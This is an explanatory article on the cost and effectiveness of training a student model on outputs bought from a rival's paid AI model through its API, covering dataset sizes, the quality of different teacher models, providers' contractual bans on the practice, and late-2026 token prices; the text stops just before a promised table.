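# The cost of collecting training data from a rival's paid AI model

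## How a company trains on a rival's outputs, and what it has to pay for

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually the stronger of the two. Laboratories often distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but a company can also buy outputs from a competitor. The firms with the most capable language models sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. A request and its answer make up an exchange. Providers bill by the token, a unit of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and usually charge more for tokens the model generates than for those the customer sends.

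The customer gets only the model's text, not the model itself, and can keep, sort and train on that text. Whether this is a cheap way to catch up with a rival depends on how much it costs to collect enough usable text, and on what the company training its own model still has to pay for afterwards.

### From prompts to a trained student

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) documented the process in unusual detail in *OpenThoughts*. They built a public dataset of 1.2 million worked answers in mathematics, coding and science, and ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices in building it improved the student model. Their teacher models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so they didn't have to pay a rival for answers. A company that buys answers through an API takes much the same steps.

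The work starts with prompts, the requests that the teacher will answer. Guha and colleagues took questions from forums, textbooks and coding contests, and had other models write more. A student trained on the best set of coding questions scored 17.2 points higher, averaged over eight benchmarks, than one trained on the worst set. They also screened questions before collecting answers, since answering every available question would have cost too much. For coding, a small, cheap model rated each question's difficulty, and they kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, a cheap model answered each question, and they kept those with the longest answers. Screening raised scores by about 4% in mathematics and 6% in coding, compared with choosing questions at random.

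Next, the company's software sends the prompts to the teacher and stores its answers. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different answer each time. Guha and colleagues collected 16 answers to each question. At that rate, 1.2 million examples need only about 75,000 questions. Storage costs almost nothing because a billion tokens of English fill four or five gigabytes.

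Where the task calls for reasoning, the answer has two parts. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) defines a reasoning example as a question paired with a teacher's response, which consists of a reasoning trace (the working that the model writes first) and a final answer. Here is an invented one, small enough to print whole:

| Part | Text | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? | 25 tokens |
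| Reasoning trace | There are 33 multiples of 3, because 3 × 33 = 99. There are 19 multiples of 5, because 5 × 19 = 95. Multiples of 15 are in both lists: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90. That makes 6. They should not count at all, so I take them out of each list: 33 − 6 = 27 and 19 − 6 = 13. The total is 27 + 13 = 40. Let me test the method on 1 to 15. One at a time: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, so 6. By the method: 5 − 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2, which makes 6. It agrees. | 200 tokens |
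| Final answer | 40 | 1 to 5 tokens |

That comes to about 230 tokens, more than the word count suggests, because digits and signs often take a token each. Real examples can be much longer. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as a teacher, allowed it up to 4,096 tokens per answer. The newsletter Interconnects, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when it estimated how much text Chinese laboratories had allegedly taken from Claude, mostly in coding and tool use. The upper figure is about 19,000 words, or about a hundred times the length of the example above. Any estimate of the bill rises in proportion to this assumed length. Most providers now hide or summarize the trace, which makes a usable example even more expensive.

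Some answers come back wrong, cut short or in an unusable format. The usable share is the fraction worth training on. For *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), researchers put 1,800 questions to a teacher model and kept the 868 it answered correctly, a usable share of 48%. The GPT-5-mini project got 1,915 valid traces from its first 2,674 requests and 493 more on a second attempt. If the researchers retried only the 759 failures, they paid for 3,433 answers and kept 2,408, a usable share of 70%.

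Strict filtering can waste money. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied various rules for picking the better ones, and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. In mathematics, no rule beat picking at random, not even having a GPT model check the answers. In coding and science, the best filters did no better than training on everything, so the team dropped filtering. The result may not carry over to long software jobs, because the team used exam-style questions and a small student model. Still, it suggests that a buyer gets more from spending on choosing questions than on filtering answers.

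Last comes the training of the student, a model that already exists. Guha and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained to write and to follow instructions. They put it through supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. For a question $q$ and a teacher's answer $y$, the training reduces this quantity, in the notation of *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) with slight changes:

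$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_S(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

$P_S$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, $y_t$, given the question and all the teacher's earlier tokens. The sum falls as the student assigns higher probabilities to the tokens the teacher wrote. After training, the student scored 53% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Its average score over 12 tests was 12.4 points higher than that of a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from its own R1.

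Leading models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. For small models, *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), relying on DeepSeek's results, treats fine-tuning on a large model's reasoning as more effective than reinforcement learning alone. But a company that wants to reach the frontier still needs reinforcement learning, which is a large expense on top of buying a rival's answers. The rival's model can write the tasks or grade the attempts, but the company's own model has to make the attempts, and Interconnects points out that generating them takes most of the computing.

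### Text instead of probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name, and their version used more than the teacher's answers. A network that classifies pictures computes a score $z_i$ for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher value evens out the probabilities, so the small ones have some influence on training. Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities at a raised temperature. In their example, a teacher classifying a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The student can learn from that ratio that a car looks more like a truck than like a vegetable, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't show.

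In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they corrected a bias in its output, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

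At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one token. The API customer receives only the chosen token. Interconnects therefore considers distillation in the technical sense, which uses those probabilities, impossible through an API, and describes today's practice as producing synthetic data.

Training on the teacher's text is less efficient than training on its full list of token probabilities. Let $p(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ the student's. With the full list, and the temperature at 1, the student would minimize $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$ at each step. With text, it minimizes $-\log q(y)$ for the single token $y$ that the teacher picked. Over many repeated picks, the second quantity averages out to the first, so text provides a noisy estimate of the same objective. Hinton and colleagues observed that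 a student with the full probabilities can often learn from much less data. An API customer who receives only text therefore has to buy more examples.

Text has still proved good enough for training. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) credits DeepSeek with showing in 2025 that supervised fine-tuning on a reasoning model's outputs can greatly improve smaller models, and lists several open projects that followed.

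### An ordinary technique under a contractual ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of abusing distillation but calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method." OpenAI has sold distillation as a service. Its *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) describes a workflow in which a customer stores the answers of a large model such as GPT-4o, filters them, fine-tunes the cheaper GPT-4o mini on them and tests the result. Storage was free, and the customer paid standard fine-tuning prices.

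Providers' terms restrict what kinds of models a customer may train on their outputs. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives customers ownership of the output but forbids them to use it to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. An earlier version of the terms (OpenAI, 2023) listed two exceptions: customers could fine-tune OpenAI's own hosted models, and they could build models that sort or classify data as long as they did not distribute them. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, which expressly includes training competing models. A laboratory that trains a rival chatbot would therefore breach the terms, even though it may pay the same price for the same tokens as a retailer that is allowed to fine-tune GPT-4o mini to sort its mail.

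OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates these restrictions, and the agreement's general bar on claims for lost profits does not apply to that customer. However, Interconnects wrote in February 2026 that no one had taken action against any of the smaller model builders.

### The separate costs

| Cost | What the money buys | Part of the harvest cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Finding, writing and screening questions: staff time and calls to cheap models | Yes |
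| Tokens | The provider's charge for reading prompts and writing answers | Yes |
| Discarded answers | Tokens in answers that the company cannot train on | Yes |
| Access and accounts | Subscriptions, minimum spending and any reseller's margin | Yes |
| The student's training | Computing for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and trials of different recipes | No |

The harvest cost is everything a company spends to obtain a usable set of teacher outputs. It excludes the cost of training the student and the legal risk, which cannot be priced from the contracts. The provider's invoice already includes the answers the company discards. One can count the tokens in every answer, or count only those in the kept answers and divide by the usable share. Dividing the total for every answer by the usable share would count the discarded answers twice. Access is a minor expense if the provider is willing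 to serve the company. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China, so a company there may have to pay a reseller, an intermediary that sells access without the provider's authorization.

Disputes over what a model cost arise when the cost of collecting data isn't separated from the cost of training. DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at $5.6 million. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, called that figure misleading in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), because it omits the cost of data that they allege DeepSeek acquired by distillation.

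Even if a teacher model's outputs are cheap to collect, training on them may not give the student all of the teacher's abilities. Interconnects reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the abilities of the leading Chinese models. The best model is also not always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the relevant tests. An API does let a company pay for computing only as it uses it, and Interconnects compares this with the very large outlay a company must make for its own research cluster.

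Providers believe that the trade favors the copier. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that distillation lets companies mimic frontier capabilities "for a fraction of the development time and cost", and the three agencies likewise allege that it reduces what Chinese companies spend on training a frontier model. Neither gives a figure for the saving. If a provider spent $1 billion on a model, collecting training data from it for $1 million would cost a thousandth as much, which a small start-up could afford. At $200 million it would cost a fifth as much, which would deter all but a few companies. How small is the fraction, and can a provider raise it through its prices, its limits on use and what it lets customers see?

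## How many examples an imitator needs

Researchers have published training sets ranging from a thousand examples to more than a million, and from a few million tokens to tens of billions. A training set near the small end of that range is enough for a company that only wants to improve its model at competition mathematics, if the model is already good. Training a general assistant or a coding agent requires far more data.

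Alpaca, released in March 2023, set the early pattern. A Stanford group collected 52,000 short answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on them, which turned a model that only continued text into one that followed instructions. (7B means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model and the usual measure of its size.) In early 2025, two projects tried using far fewer examples. For *s1*, researchers gathered 59,000 samples and kept 1,000, each a question with a reasoning trace from a Google model. *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* used about as many. Guha and colleagues describe both datasets as hand-picked hard questions.

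DeepSeek worked on a larger scale, fine-tuning six smaller open models on 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts these at around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion in total. Other groups soon distilled R1 themselves, typically using datasets of mathematics or coding problems with one or more checked reasoning traces from R1 (*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). OpenThoughts 3, the dataset that Guha and colleagues built, has 1.2 million examples, which are longer than DeepSeek's. Traces in a sample of 12,000 averaged 11,600 tokens, which puts the full set near 14 billion tokens.

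The largest open datasets exceed that. Interconnects gives 20 billion tokens for the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, a fully open model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for all the Olmo 3 family's training after pretraining, and 37.5 billion for SmolTalk2, another open dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32B reasoning model performs close to the level of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B.

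Training an agent takes examples called traces, each recording a whole session in which a model issues a command, reads what the computer returns and decides what to do next. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 100,000 of them. One subset of 9,859 traces contained 145 million tokens, an average of 14,700 each. At that rate, the full set holds roughly 1.5 billion tokens. Some of those tokens are computer output that the teacher model read but didn't write.

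| Training set | Examples | Tokens per example | Total tokens | Teacher | Student and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | Short answers, no traces | – | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA 7B learned to follow instructions |
| s1 (2025) | 1,000 | 5,000 (assumed, as for R1) | 5 million | Google's Gemini | 32B: 56.7% on AIME 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1's students (2025) | 800,000 | 5,000 | 4 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 32B: 72.6% on AIME 2024 |
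| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 11,600 | 14 billion | QwQ-32B | 7B: 69.0% on AIME 2024 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | – | – | 20 billion | Partly the OpenThoughts recipe | 32B: close to Qwen 3 32B |
| OpenThoughts-Agent (2026) | 100,000 | 14,700 | 1.5 billion | GLM-4.7 | 32B: 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified |

SWE-bench Verified tests how well a model fixes bugs in real software projects. The totals for s1, OpenThoughts 3 and OpenThoughts-Agent are estimates, calculated as the number of examples times their average length.

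### What a thousand examples can teach

Training on a thousand examples took s1's 32B student to 56.7% on AIME 2024. Bespoke-Stratos-7B, trained on 17,000 examples from R1, scored 14.3% in a comparison by Guha and colleagues, and the 7B model they started from in their own work scored 15.0% without such training. The most likely reason the s1 student did so much better with a seventeenth of the data is that it was a larger and better model to begin with.

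Five million tokens cannot hold much mathematics. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, the first stage of training for the 7B version of Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens, over a million times as many. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in this early stage, and that later training mostly brings out what is there. On that view, the student had already learned algebra, and s1's examples taught it to write at length, check the result, and try another route if it fails.

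s1 drew attention because its accuracy rose as the model reasoned for longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found the same pattern in both distilled and undistilled models, and traced it mainly to the short end of the range, where the model's reasoning had been cut off. This supports part of the account above, since at least some of what the thousand examples seemed to have taught was present without them.

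Broad imitation takes many kinds of examples, because practice in one kind of task helps only a little with others. Raoof and colleagues trained an 8B student model on sets of 10,000 traces that differed only in where the tasks came from. Training on software repair tasks took it to 32.3% on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Training on questions from a forum for computer users took it to 13.3% on the SWE-bench sample and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. A company that wants both skills has to collect both kinds of examples, and a general assistant needs dozens of skills.

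### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

Two years before s1, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that student models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style and got better at following instructions, but fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble seeing the difference. The researchers inferred that a company could protect its lead by building a powerful base model, which is the model before fine-tuning.

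By 2025, a 7B student trained only by imitation was solving half the problems on AIME. One change since 2023 was that anyone could download a far better base model than LLaMA, which the 2023 work started from. That work's conclusion notes the large gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT, and acknowledges that a group with a base model as competent as its rival's could easily mimic the rival's behavior.

The other change was that the answers now included the working. Guha and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took 12,000 of their examples and removed the passages in which the teacher model expressed doubt and tried again, which cut the average trace from 11,600 tokens to 328. The student's average score over four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. It did worse than the untrained model on two mathematics tests, scoring 5.0% against 15.0% on AIME 2024 and 61.8% against 70.8% on MATH500, a set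 of 500 problems. The editing was crude, and broken reasoning may account for some of the drop. But scores also fell when the researchers left the traces whole and dropped those over a length limit, to 42.3 with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 34.2 with a limit of 2,048, though these sets also had fewer examples.

The 2023 finding has held up better on factual knowledge. After training on all 1.2 million examples, Guha and colleagues' student model scored 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by subject experts, down from 12.7% before training. Epoch AI likewise notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled, often do worse on recall-heavy tasks. A student can learn a method from a few thousand tokens, but it has to learn facts one at a time.

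### What each doubling buys

Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so the natural measure is the gain per doubling. If a student scores $S_1$ after $N_1$ examples and $S_2$ after $N_2$, the gain is

$$g = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{\log_2 (N_2/N_1)}$$

Guha and colleagues give scores for the same 7B student after 100,000 examples and after 1.2 million, which is 3.6 doublings:

| Test | Untrained | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples | Points per doubling |
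|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 4.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 | 3.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding), 2023–24 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 5.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 0.8 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 0.3 |

Scores on the hard mathematics and coding tests were still rising at the largest training set size. MATH500 scores were nearly at the maximum, and GPQA scores had leveled off well below it. Scores dipped and jumped as the training set grew, and variation between repeated training runs on the same data did not fully explain why.

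A steady gain per doubling of the data means that each additional point costs the buyer more than the last. Going from 600,000 examples to 1.2 million might add four points on AIME 2024, and the next four would take another 1.2 million examples.

A better recipe for the data can help as much as doubling the number of examples several times. A 7B student trained on the million examples in OpenThoughts 2, the previous version of this dataset, scored 38.7% on AIME 2025 and 47.0% on GPQA. A student trained on 100,000 examples from the new version did better on both (41.0% and 51.0%), though it trailed on AIME 2024 and on coding. The same holds for agent data. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, trained on 264,000 examples, averaged 40.9% over seven agent tests. The model that Raoof and colleagues trained from the same starting point on 100,000 examples averaged 44.8%.

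Agent scores flatten early if the company runs out of new tasks. When Raoof and colleagues went from 31,600 traces to 100,000 by having the teacher repeat the same tasks, the score rose 3 points on the SWE-bench sample and fell 2 on Terminal-Bench, both within the margin of error. The smallest of their four task sources, a forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency, had 997 questions, so they had a model rewrite those into more than 21,000 versions. With these tasks included, the same increase in traces added 7.7 points on the SWE-bench sample and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench, or 4.6 and 3.0 per doubling. They have not tested sets of millions of traces.

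Having the teacher take over partway through a student's attempts can be cheaper than collecting more full demonstrations. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) first trained a student on 1,520 demonstrations of terminal tasks. It then let the student attempt 760 of those tasks, stopped each attempt at a random point, and had the teacher continue for three turns. A new student trained on 760 of the original demonstrations and the 760 short continuations beat the best student trained on demonstrations alone, from sets of up to 15,209, by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.4). The teacher's work cost 83% less. The continuations show how to recover from a weak student's mistakes, which a teacher starting from scratch rarely makes. The saving was much smaller on a question-answering test (20%) and in a simulated household (5%), where the gain in accuracy over demonstrations alone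 was too small to be sure of.

A company can also use its own computing in place of some bought examples. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B student on 10,000 traces, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. It averaged 27.9% over the seven agent tests, slightly above the 27.4% reached by a student of the same size trained on 100,000 traces without reinforcement learning.

### Small students keep less

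DeepSeek gave its students the same 800,000 examples, which makes them a fair test of how much a small model can absorb. Epoch AI lists their scores:

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
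| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has about 660 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the 32B student is closer to it in computing per token than in total size. On AIME, the 32B student reached 91% of R1's score, while the smallest student, at 1.5B, reached 36%. The problems on MATH are easier, and there even the smallest student reached 86% of R1's score, so a company that looked only at MATH would wrongly think it had copied nearly all of R1's ability. On GPQA, where random guessing among four options gives 25%, the smallest student scored 33.8%.

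*DeepSeek-R1* shows that the 1.5B and 7B students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, while the 14B and 32B students started from general versions. The gap in mathematics between the small and large students would probably be somewhat wider if all four had started from the same kind of model.

More data makes up for some of the difference in size. A 7B student trained by Guha and colleagues scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, about level with DeepSeek's 14B student, after training on 50% more examples with more than twice as many tokens in each. But there is a limit to how far extra data can help. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it across a broad range of abilities. An imitator that wants frontier performance therefore needs a large student, which it must build or download before it can use the answers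 it buys.

### Good prompts are scarcer than answers

An imitator with a budget can buy another million answers, but it also needs prompts to send to the model. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, says that typical fine-tuning sets have around a million prompts and that getting them is now often the hardest part.

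Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of agent tasks, keeping the teacher, the student and the number of traces fixed. The student's score on the SWE-bench sample ranged from 0% to 32.3% depending on the source. When the tasks were fixed and the teacher varied, the score ranged only from 21.7% to 33.3%. At 100,000 traces, using eight sources was not reliably better than using four, and using sixteen did worse on every test.

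Choosing good examples requires starting with many more prompts than one keeps. Guha and colleagues started with 3 million mathematics questions and ended up with 850,000 examples, even though they used each surviving question up to 16 times. A company that screens only after the teacher has answered also pays for the answers it rejects. If s1's 59,000 samples had all needed bought answers, each example in the final set would have cost 59 times the price of one answer.

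A prompt for an agent includes more than a written instruction. A task such as "find out why this program crashes" needs the program, a machine on which it crashes and, if anyone is to check the result, a test that passes once the fault is fixed. Lambert says prompts with carefully designed environments like this are especially hard to get, because the laboratory will want to reuse them for reinforcement learning. The bill for using the teacher model includes little of the expense of preparing these tasks.

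### The best model is often not the best teacher

Guha and colleagues preferred QwQ-32B as a teacher to the stronger R1, and Raoof and colleagues also found that a stronger model can be a worse teacher. They tried five teachers on the same agent tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the tests itself, but its student did worst, averaging 11.9% over three tests. The students of GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, all Chinese open-weight models, averaged about 18%.

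OpenAI hides its models' reasoning and the Chinese models show theirs, which may partly explain why the Chinese models teach better, but it can't be the whole explanation. Guha and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer s1's thousand questions again, with its reasoning included. A student trained on those answers scored 51.5% on GPQA, compared with 63.6% for a student of R1 and 59.6% for the original s1, even though Claude itself scored about 76% and R1 71.5%. Nobody has a good theory of why some models teach better than others. Lambert reports that both the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that people wouldn't expect.

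This weakens the case for paying frontier prices. If an open-weight model is as good a teacher of mathematics or terminal work as the leading closed model, the imitator can run it on its own machines and pay its rival nothing. Lambert thinks distillation matters less and less to the final result as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training, and calls the first round of fine-tuning the start of a long and strenuous process.

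The closed model is worth paying for where the open ones have little to offer. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which the American laboratories are far ahead. A laboratory new to the field could buy a first set of worked answers and build from there. Interconnects says that a laboratory without a full training pipeline for some ability can get "massive performance boosts" by quickly distilling some data from the leader in it. That fits the s1 result. A company gains the most from buying the first few thousand examples of a new skill, and very little from adding to a million examples of a familiar one.

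### Three reference sizes

The number of tokens a company must buy depends on the examples it wants to keep ($N$), their average length in tokens ($L$) and the usable share ($u$):

$$T = \frac{N \times L}{u}$$

The sizes below set $u$ to 1, so they count only what the student trains on.

| Purpose | Examples | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow skill | 1,000 | 5 to 12 million | s1 and LIMO, at R1's and OpenThoughts 3's average lengths |
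| General reasoning | 800,000 | 4 billion | DeepSeek-R1's students |
| Broad agent training | 2 to 10 million exchanges | 20 to 100 billion or more | Olmo 3's fine-tuning set; estimates of alleged collection from Claude |

The narrow size assumes that the student model is already strong and that the buyer knows which thousand questions to ask. If the buyer instead has to buy answers to all 59,000 questions and keep only a thousand, which is s1's selection rate, the size grows to about 300 million tokens.

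The estimate of dataset size is best supported for general reasoning, because DeepSeek published both the recipe and the results. The estimate still depends on how long the traces are. If they were as long as those in OpenThoughts 3, 800,000 traces would total 9.3 billion tokens instead of 4 billion. If only 70% of the collected tokens are usable, an imitator would have to collect 5.7 billion to end up with 4 billion.

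The size estimate for agents is the least certain. Its lower end comes from a general model's fine-tuning set rather than one made for agents. Its upper end, 100 billion tokens, is Epoch AI's estimate of what the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected, which rests on Anthropic's allegations and assumes 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. An imitator could use more, since Interconnects considers ten times Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens a very reasonable amount to train on. But the best published agent set gets its results from 1.5 billion tokens, and no public experiment shows how much a student model gains from going from there to 100 billion.

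## The bill at published API prices

Providers publish what they charge per token, so the cost of a training set of known size takes only a few multiplications. The harvest cost $H$ is

$$H = \frac{N}{u}\,(L_{in}\,p_{in} + L_{out}\,p_{out})(1-d) + Q + A$$

$N$ is the number of examples the company keeps and $u$ is the share of answers it can use, so $N/u$ is the number of answers it pays for. $L_{in}$ and $L_{out}$ are the average numbers of tokens it sends and receives per answer, and $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ are the prices of those tokens. $d$ is any discount, $Q$ is the cost of the prompts and $A$ is the cost of access.

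Requests that fail outright usually cost nothing, so $u$ excludes them. Google doesn't charge for a request that returns an error, though since November 2026 it has charged for Gemini 4 answers longer than 32,000 tokens even if the connection times out.

Output tokens include the model's reasoning and its final answer. The input for a math question is usually small, but it can exceed the output when the question comes with a document. Anthropic estimates that a PDF research paper takes about 125,000 tokens. At $8 per million tokens, sending it costs $1, while a 5,000-token answer at $40 per million costs 20 cents.

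The main discount is for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. This suits an imitator, which has no users waiting for a reply. Large customers can also negotiate prices below the published ones.

### Prices in late 2026

The prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's price list, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. For open-weight teachers, the table uses two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Kimi publishes K3's price in dollars, and its *Model Pricing* sets batch requests at 60% of the standard price. TechNode (2026) reported V4.1 Flash's prices in yuan, converted here at an assumed 7 yuan to the dollar. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed for the same customer and kept for reuse.

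| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Batch input / output | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $4 / $20 | Anthropic, 1 December |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $2 / $10 | Anthropic, 1 December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $4 / $20 | OpenAI, 21 November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $1 / $5 | OpenAI, 21 November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $2 / $10 | Google Cloud, from 1 December |
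| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $0.15 | $15 | $1.50 / $7.50 | Google Cloud, 30 November |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | $3 | $0.30 | $15 | $1.80 / $9 | Kimi, July |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | $0.29 | $0.006 | $1.14 | $0.14 / $0.57 (off-peak) | TechNode, 10 September |

All prices are per million tokens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each charge five times as much for output as for input, and each takes 50% off batch requests. OpenAI also takes 30% off background requests if it is allowed up to two hours to finish them, and 40% off if it is allowed up to eight hours.

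DeepSeek charges half its peak rate outside peak hours, which works much like a batch discount. In early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed seven peak hours a day from Monday to Friday, so a buyer in no hurry can easily avoid them.

V4.1 Flash is a serious candidate for a teacher. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranked an updated version just behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 among large open-weight models. Its output costs a thirty-fifth as much as output from Fable 5.2 or Astra. But open weights don't guarantee a low price. Kimi K3 costs as much per token as Gemini 4 Neon, except that its cached input costs twice as much.

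### Prices since 2024

The price of a leading model has moved up and down since 2024, while the price of any fixed level of ability has fallen fast. The first column of the table below shows successive high-end models from two companies. The older prices come from OpenAI's *Pricing* of September 2026 and lists Anthropic published between 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Year of release | Input | Output |
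|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | $10 | $30 |
| o1 | 2024 | $15 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 2024 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | $8 | $40 |

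OpenAI's output price is a third higher than it was for GPT-4 Turbo, and four times what it was for GPT-5. Anthropic's has fallen by almost half since Opus 3, though it rose when the company introduced the Fable models above the Opus line. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that, across the market, prices of the cheapest class of models have halved about every 1.1 years and those of the middle class every 1.55 years, but a steady decline explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices. The paper attributes the weak trend in flagship prices to reasoning models, which cost 31.5 times as much as others on average.

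Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions had fallen by a factor of 40 a year. Across six benchmarks, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. Epoch AI later estimated a yearly factor of 5 to 10, but cautioned that small distilled models do better on benchmarks than in other uses, which may exaggerate the trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH500 but only 3.2 on AIME 2024.

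In September 2026, for example, DeepSeek replaced V4-Pro with V4.1 Flash, which it said performed better. V4-Pro had cost $1.98 per million output tokens off-peak, and V4.1 Flash cost about $0.57, a cut of 71%. Falling prices help an imitator that will settle for last year's best abilities much more than one that wants to copy each new flagship.

Longer answers have also raised the cost of each example. A 500-token answer from GPT-4o, at its later price of $10 per million tokens, cost half a cent. A 5,000-token answer from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 cents, 40 times as much, although the price per token has only quadrupled.

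### Pricing the three reference sizes

DeepSeek trained its smaller R1 models on 800,000 answers. If a company buys that many answers of 5,000 tokens each and can use them all, it pays for 4 billion output tokens. At $25 per million, which Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8, the formula gives a bill of $100,000. The batch discount halves that to $50,000. Questions of 200 tokens each would add only $800 at the standard input price of $5 per million, so the next two tables leave input out.

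The table below applies the late-2026 prices to the three sizes, still counting every answer as usable and, for now, treating the agent set as ordinary output.

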